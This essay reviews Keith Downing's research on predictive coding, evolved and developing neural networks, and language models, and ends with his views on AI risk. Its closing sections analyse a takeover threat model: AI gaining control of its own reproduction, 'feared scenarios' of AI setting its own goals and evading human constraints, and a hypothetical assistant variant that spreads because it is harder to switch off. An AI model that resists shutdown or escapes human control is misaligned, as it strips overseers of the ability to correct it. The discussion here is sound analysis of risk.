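The three-unit chain shows why this works. After the forward pass, the hidden activity is 0.5 and the output error is 0.75, so the second weight's update is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. One full step then raises the hidden activity to 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. The hidden error is now 0.375, and so is the first weight's update. Further settling would break the match with backpropagation's updates.

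The last condition matters in networks with connections that skip layers, such as the transformers behind large language models. An error arrives sooner through these connections than through the layers they skip, so a weight that updates only once is adjusted for only part of it. Salvatori and colleagues solve this by inserting units that pass the signal along unchanged into the skip connections. They conclude that predictive coding and backpropagation differ mainly in the timing with which errors spread.

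Rosenbaum is more sceptical. He found that the strict form of predictive coding, in which activities settle freely, doesn't compute the true gradients. To get them, he had to hold the predictions at their values from the forward pass, a step that the usual mathematical derivation of predictive coding doesn't justify. He showed that with a step size of 1, the modified method is just "backpropagation with extra steps", and any neural circuit that could run it could run backpropagation directly.

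This criticism seems right about brains. The equivalence shows that local operations can produce backpropagation's updates, so the need for distant information doesn't rule backpropagation out, but this doesn't establish that a brain meets the conditions. Changing each layer's weights at exactly the right step requires something like a central clock, which conflicts with Whittington and Bogacz's requirement of minimal outside control. The version that settles without a clock is more plausible, but it isn't backpropagation. Downing proposes using predictive coding instead of backpropagation, which only requires the strict version to learn well enough, not to be equivalent.

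Rosenbaum also questions how to interpret the errors. He gave a large image-recognition network a photograph that it correctly identified as a triceratops. The prediction errors were largest at the pixels showing the animal, even though the label made it unsurprising. When he labelled a picture of a carousel "bald eagle", the errors became much larger overall, as expected. He tried only a few images, on a network trained by backpropagation, but the result complicates the search for error neurons in the cortex, since such neurons might respond strongly to features that are important but fully expected.

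### Depth and computing cost

Standard predictive coding is slow on ordinary computers because the network has to settle before every update. Salvatori and colleagues timed single updates on several kinds of network. For a transformer, backpropagation took 20 milliseconds, standard predictive coding took 1,843, and their exact version took 21. Across all the networks, standard predictive coding was roughly 75 to 160 times slower than backpropagation.

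Rosenbaum found a smaller gap in a five-layer network on MNIST, where training took 31 seconds with strict predictive coding and 8 with backpropagation. He then tried a six-layer network with about 140 times as many adjustable parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Strict predictive coding failed to learn, and its error grew during training. The version with fixed predictions learned, but took 848 seconds, compared with 58 for backpropagation. Taking full steps cut the 848 seconds to 300.

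A 2023 survey by Salvatori, Mali, Rao, Friston and colleagues called predictive coding promising for machine learning, but judged the field "far away from large-scale applications", as The Decoder reported in *Could predictive coding be the next big thing in artificial intelligence*. Salvatori and colleagues hoped for software and hardware that would exploit the method's parallelism. Local learning would have a clearer advantage on a machine where every unit has its own processor and all units settle at once. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) also describes the method as historically requiring more computation than backpropagation, but points to recent improvements.

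In *Equilibrium propagation beyond energy based models*, Kendall presents work on another local alternative to backpropagation, but he writes that gradient descent using backpropagation is the only method proven to scale to the largest networks, including language models. Downing's slides cite work by Bogacz and his colleagues as grounds for "practical optimism" about predictive coding. Results from small networks justify that optimism, but the evidence from larger ones is much weaker.

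### Does the cortex compute gradients after all?

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from backpropagation's success. He argues that the cortex must approximate it because nothing else is known to produce powerful learning in deep networks. That inference is open to doubt, since evolution may have found a method that engineers haven't. His account of how the cortex could approximate backpropagation is more persuasive, and it answers Downing's objection about distance.

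In O'Reilly's theory, the same neurons represent first the prediction and then the outcome. Input arrives, and the network settles into a prediction. The outcome then changes the activity of the output neurons, and ordinary two-way connections spread the change back to the hidden neurons. The difference in a neuron's activity between the two phases approximates its δ. The two-phase approach goes back to the Boltzmann machine. O'Reilly places the comparison in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, where many weak inputs from higher cortical areas supply the prediction. A few very strong inputs from lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, supply the outcome.

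A synapse could measure the difference by subtracting a slow average of recent activity from a fast one. O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026), who made pairs of connected neurons fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at the same or another rate for the next 100. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 spikes per second strengthened the synapse and a fall from 50 to 25 weakened it. Steady firing at either rate had no net effect.

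These results are hard to reconcile with simple Hebbian learning, including the energy rule on Downing's slides, which predicts the most strengthening when both neurons fire steadily at 50. They show that synapses can respond to a change in activity. They don't establish O'Reilly's whole theory, because the experimenters set the firing rates themselves, in tissue outside the body, and so didn't test whether such changes signal errors in a working brain.

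O'Reilly also rejects the error neurons of predictive coding, because they would require separate populations and pathways for predictions, outcomes and errors, and he sees no significant evidence of that separation in the cortex. He adds that in the standard model only errors travel upwards beyond the first layer, whereas higher areas of the cortex clearly represent the stimulus. He is defending his own theory, and researchers still disagree about where the cortex computes its errors.

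Downing and O'Reilly disagree less than their statements about backpropagation suggest. O'Reilly's theory avoids the long-distance signals that Downing objects to, because each synapse uses only the changing activity of the two neurons it connects. The theory's subtraction of a slow average from a fast one also resembles how Downing's bacterium detects a change in sugar. Downing's account of how prediction evolved from measuring change would fit O'Reilly's theory at least as well as it fits the error units of predictive coding.

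## Evolved networks, language models and Downing's view of AI's future

A learning rule adjusts the connections in a network, but engineers usually choose which units exist and which of them can connect. In chapters 6 and 7 of Downing's book, simulated evolution and development determine this structure instead.

### Networks that evolve, grow and learn

Downing calls the results POE networks, for phylogenetic (evolving), ontogenetic (developing) and epigenetic (learning). Most biologists now use "epigenetic" for lasting changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence. A typical run starts with a population of random genomes, the recipes for networks that Downing describes on his homepage. Each network controls a simulated animal and adjusts its own weights by a local rule. The program scores the animals, copies the genomes of the best ones with small random changes, and starts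 again. The next generation inherits these genomes but not what the animals learned.

A genome that acts as a recipe for growing a network is much shorter than one that acts as a blueprint, because it can describe a type of neuron once and reuse the description. A network of 1,000 units can have a million connections, so a blueprint with one gene per weight would need a million genes. Growth also makes random changes less destructive. Chapter 6 opens with facilitated variation, the theory that flexible developmental processes help organisms turn random mutations into workable bodies. If a mutation lengthens a limb, the nerves and blood vessels grow to fit without mutations of their own.

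On the 2024 slides, Downing lists the parts he would supply: local gradients, integration, inhibition, comparators, several timescales and modular mechanisms. He wants the search to be fairly unrestricted otherwise, because the brain contains many different designs for predictors. But a comparator and a delay already make up most of a predictive circuit, so the more parts the programmer supplies, the less evolution has to discover. Rewarding accurate forecasts also selects for prediction directly, so rewarding only survival in a fast-changing world would be a fairer test of whether prediction emerges.

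### From DEACANN to D'Arcy

Downing's own POE model, D'Arcy, has a forerunner called DEACANN. *A Neural-Group Basis for Evolving and Developing Neural Networks* (Downing, 2006) describes DEACANN in enough detail to follow by hand. Both systems draw on two theories of brain development. Gerald Edelman's Neural Darwinism holds that neurons compete to form connections and that poorly connected ones die. Terrence Deacon's Displacement Theory adds that large populations of neurons win connections at the expense of small ones, so brain regions end up scaled to the senses and muscles they serve.

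DEACANN applies this competition to whole groups of neurons. With the paper's typical constants, the strength with which group i invades group j is

I_ij = S_i S_j (T + 1) · 0.5 M_ij / (1 + D_ij)

where S is a group's size, T the time elapsed, M the chemical compatibility of the two groups and D the distance between them. For groups of size 2 and 3 with M = 0.8, D = 1 and T = 0, the strength is 1.2. If the first group doubles in size, so does the strength.

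After adjusting for competition, the program adds up each group's incoming and outgoing strengths to get its connectivity. The group's size then changes by 0.1 times the difference between its connectivity and the average. Three groups with connectivities of 12, 9 and 6 would change by +0.3, 0 and −0.3. A bigger group invades more strongly in the next round, so an early lead tends to grow. After five to ten rounds, the program converts the sizes and strengths into individual neurons and connections. Evolution sets properties such as each group's compatibility, its learning rate and how many rounds it keeps growing, but not the individual connections.

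Downing left out the growth of individual axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, because simulating it takes a lot of computation. D'Arcy adds growth back. Downing presents it as an extension of a 2003 model by van Ooyen and colleagues, in which electrical activity controls the growth of neurites (a neuron's axons and dendrites). For each neurite, evolution sets a location on a two-dimensional map, a time constant, limits on growth, a density of neurons, and whether its effect is excitatory or inhibitory. A single fibre has no density of neurons, so D'Arcy's "neurite" is probably a larger unit. One section of chapter 7 is called "Neurites to Neurons in D'Arcy". Growth and learning overlap, each with its own critical period. Some neurites are neuromodulatory, meaning they influence how other neurons learn, much as dopamine does in the basal ganglia.

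The time constants matter because they set how quickly each neuron in D'Arcy's continuous-time recurrent network moves towards its input. Suppose the input jumps from 0 to 10. A fast neuron that closes half the gap at each step goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, while a slow one that closes a tenth of it goes to 1, 1.9 and 2.71. If the fast neuron excites a third neuron and the slow one inhibits it, the third receives 4, 5.6 and 6.04, and this signal then fades to zero as the first two approach 10. This circuit is a change detector like the ones Downing finds in animals, and evolution could build it by setting two time constants and making one connection inhibitory.

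It is unclear whether D'Arcy has ever evolved such a circuit. The slides describe its design but give no results. The headings in chapter 7 cover the model, its peripherals and its neuromodulators. None of them mentions an experiment, though the chapter may still contain one. D'Arcy is best treated as a proposal until results turn up.

*Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (Hill, 2025) describes a related network called SAPIN. Its cells sit on a two-dimensional grid and learn by reducing local prediction errors, and the network also changes its own structure. This is close to the developmental and learning parts of Downing's plan, but SAPIN does not include evolution.

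Evolution takes the most computation, because a hundred genomes over 500 generations require 50,000 simulated lifetimes, each with its own growth and learning. Downing replies that POE systems can now use the big data and graphics processors behind deep learning's success. That should help, but graphics processors work best when they repeat the same operation over large, regular blocks of numbers, and a population of irregular, growing networks doesn't fit that pattern well. The Hebbian learning rule is also a handicap. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neuroevolution* that it needs no target outputs but can't use them either, so it is generally less powerful than gradient descent. Many researchers compromise by evolving a network's layout and training its weights with backpropagation.

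### Common sense from the next word

After presenting D'Arcy, Downing asks whether the common sense emerging in systems such as ChatGPT is a better route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which his 2025 slides define as a single AI equal to humans on many or most tasks. He is generous to ask, because these systems are based on almost none of the methods he has just proposed.

A large language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *AI & I*, Downing shows how text written by people supplies its own training examples, without anyone having to label it. If the model predicts each word from the three before it, the seven words "The recent indictments of the former president" give four examples. The first pairs "The recent indictments" with "of", the second pairs "recent indictments of" with "the", and so on. (The slide's formula, N − k + 1, gives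 five because it also counts the last three words, which have no word after them.)

Downing compares three attempts to give machines common sense. In the 1980s, researchers tried to write it down as logic. The longest-running project, Cyc, has taken over 2,000 person-years and produced more than 24 million axioms, with what he calls "very limited success". In the 1990s, researchers in artificial life, Downing's own field, hoped that simulated creatures would acquire it from experience. Language models then learned a surprising amount of it from text alone, and he concludes that common sense "appears to have emerged from prediction".

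His evidence is a set of conversations with ChatGPT 3.5. In one, he describes cycling over potholes in long trousers, on a bike with no chain guard, with a vial of nitroglycerine in his backpack. The model correctly warned that the trousers could catch in the chain and that a jolt could set off the explosive. It also suggested that friction between the trousers and the bike might detonate the vial, even though the vial was on his back. In another conversation, he asked for the next three words of a sentence and kept getting two. These are single trials that Downing chose himself, on a model that is now several generations old. They do show practical knowledge of the kind Cyc's builders had struggled to achieve, and nobody had entered it as rules.

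*Predictive learning*, an online textbook chapter, calls prediction the primary driver of learning in current language models, but these models learn by backpropagation, the method Downing wants to replace. Language models therefore support his view that prediction is a powerful thing to learn, but they aren't evidence that local rules are enough to learn it.

Developers also add reinforcement learning after the prediction training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a clear case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had already learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek compared the reward for each answer with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. Downing could fairly point out that this average is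 an expectation, and that averaging is one of his two basic predictors. But the goal of this stage is to get the answer right, and predicting human text is no longer enough.

Downing's best example of how prediction might lead to deeper understanding is AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind. A conventional theorem prover deduces everything it can from a diagram. If it doesn't reach the goal, a language model proposes an extra point or line, and the prover tries again. According to the 2025 slides, the model's training examples come from a program that draws random figures, such as a circle and a point P outside it, with one line from P crossing the circle at A and B and another at C and D. The program joins A to D and B to C, finds similar triangles and deduces that PA × PB = PC × PD. The two joining lines don't appear in that conclusion, so the program records them as the creative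 step that a solver would have to think of. Downing says the system generates millions of these cases. He takes the ability to propose such constructions as a sign of deeper understanding, though the theorem prover still has to check whether they work.

Learning by prediction doesn't make a system good at forecasting events. Downing asked ChatGPT what would happen when Marlon, just out of prison for armed robbery and short of money, passed an unattended jewellery shop with its door open. The model described what would follow if he stole and if he didn't, without giving odds, then had him walk away because the harder choice "is usually the right one". That is a plausible end to a short story, and the model's training rewards roughly that kind of plausibility. In the same slides, Downing lists loan repayment, hiring and repeat offending as prediction tasks on which older AI systems had failed,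 and asks whether a language model would do better.

### Are modern systems still brittle?

In both the 2024 and 2025 slides, Downing also calls modern AI systems "very specific and brittle". The accompanying chart shows separate systems with high, narrow peaks at chess, Go, poetry, driving and finance, and one human with moderate ability at all of them. This description fits poorly with the slides on language models, because a single language model can write poetry, explain chess openings and discuss investments.

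Models were also managing longer tasks. In March 2025, three months before Downing's talk, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the length of task a model can complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the best model had reached about an hour. Models still fail half the time at tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are largely software, so the results are little guide to progress in driving. The leading models may still be "brittle" in places, but they are no longer "very specific".

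### Threats now and later

In 2014 Downing wrote a feature article, listed on his NTNU staff page, called "Vi blir neppe robotenes slaver" ("We will hardly become the robots' slaves"). The title suggests he thought that outcome unlikely. His later lectures include robotic takeover among AI's dangers, but as a distant one. *The Ascent of AI* lists two long-term threats, runaway intelligence and robotic takeover. The short-term threats are civil discord, chaos in financial markets, reckless release of AI, its subtle influence on people, disruption of the job market and widespread cognitive decline. *A Perspective on AI* has a similar list, which marks robotic takeover "Future??" and everything else "Now", including automated warfare and cyber warfare.

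A chart in several of the lectures connects the two time frames. In the expert systems of 1970 to 1990, people supplied the rules. Early machine learning extracted rules from cases that people had described and labelled. Later systems needed only raw data with labels, such as scans marked by a doctor, and generative AI needs no labels. The last row, "Feared Scenarios", shows AI setting its own goals and getting around human constraints. Downing adds in 2025 that "all this bootstrapping is booting humans out of the loop".

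The last step on the chart, where the system chooses its own goals, differs in kind from the others. Automating labels saves labour, but engineers still choose what the system learns to do, however much free training data it has. People also still do some of the work in the earlier stages. In *Artificial Intelligence for Real People*, Downing mentions Kenyan workers who earned under $2 an hour labelling disturbing material for ChatGPT.

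### Could natural selection take over?

Downing draws an argument about AI risk from his work on simulated evolution. Evolution requires reproduction with inheritance, variation, and differences in survival. AI technology already meets all three conditions, but through artificial selection, as in dog breeding, because people control its reproduction and variation and keep whatever is useful to them. If AI gained control of its own reproduction and variation, natural selection would replace artificial selection, and the systems that spread would be those that were good at surviving and reproducing.

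Downing thinks people control hardware well but software less well. An animal's brain and body reproduce together, whereas a program can spread to machines that already exist. He also expects AI to become a larger part of the environment that selects new AI, since buyers often choose products that work with the technology they have.

The premise about software holds for small programs and for models whose weights anyone can download. A leading model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run, so control of that hardware still limits how far copies can spread. Downing's slide also gives AI the goal of surviving and reproducing, which the argument doesn't need, since bacteria evolve without goals. Suppose 1% of the copies of an assistant belong to a variant that users find slightly harder to switch off, and that this variant multiplies 10% faster each month than the others. It will make up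 half of all copies in about four years, whether or not it has goals. People would still be doing the copying, so artificial and natural selection are less distinct than Downing presents them.

One objection is that an AI in control of its own variation might not allow any, and natural selection requires variation. Digital copies can be exact, and a system with goals would have reason to keep its successors from drifting away from those goals. The objection is good if a single system dominates, but weaker if many compete, because systems that change and improve could displace exact copies. Downing's argument therefore depends on how many independent systems there are as well as on who controls them.

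### Too much agency, too soon

A nearer danger is the reckless release of AI, which Downing sums up as "too much AI, with too much agency, too soon" and blames on competition. An army that waits for a human to approve each shot reacts more slowly than one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove the human. The argument from delay applies here too, with the person as the source of the delay. Technology companies face similar pressure to release chatbots early, and trading programs make many decisions a second. The same slide includes a line about a "race to recklessness", which comes from Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

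### People who stop thinking

Downing returns most often to the threat of cognitive decline. *Artificial Intelligence for Real People* reproduces a conversation in which he tells a chatbot, in Norwegian, that he is afraid people will become dumber because they depend on AI to think for them. In his account, constant interruptions leave people with less capacity for deep thought, so they rely more on automated suggestions, which push them towards doing what similar people do. This makes them easier to predict, which makes the next suggestion more effective.

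This makes prediction work against the people it is meant to serve. A recommender that nudges its users into habits reduces its errors by making their behavior fit its predictions, which is one way to reduce error in Friston's theory. The mechanism is plausible, but the lectures support it mainly with diagrams and quotations from writers such as Nicholas Carr and Jacob Ward. They include no measurements showing that people who use AI reason worse than they did before.

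Downing applies the same argument to work. People whose jobs disappeared used to retrain, but he says machines can now retrain too, and faster. His advice is that people "need to keep applying themselves" if they want to keep applying for jobs. He illustrates the alternative with a story about the economist Milton Friedman, who saw labourers digging with shovels instead of machines. When Friedman was told that it was a jobs project, he asked why they didn't use spoons. Downing doesn't want people to be like the spoons, kept on for work that a machine does better.

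Downing would rather have AI that solves problems together with people and helps them learn. His model is Knowledge Navigator, a 1987 Apple video about a computerised assistant, and he asks whether the field should move back in that direction "for the good of humanity". He also suggests funding online services through subscriptions instead of advertising, and recommending things that broaden people's interests, which he calls "technically trivial". But companies that earn money from attention have little reason to change their recommendations in this way, and Downing heads his diagram of the problem "How to incentivise this??" The abstract for a later NTNU talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Real Consequences*, expresses the hope that listeners will see these trends as uncertain and open to individual influence.
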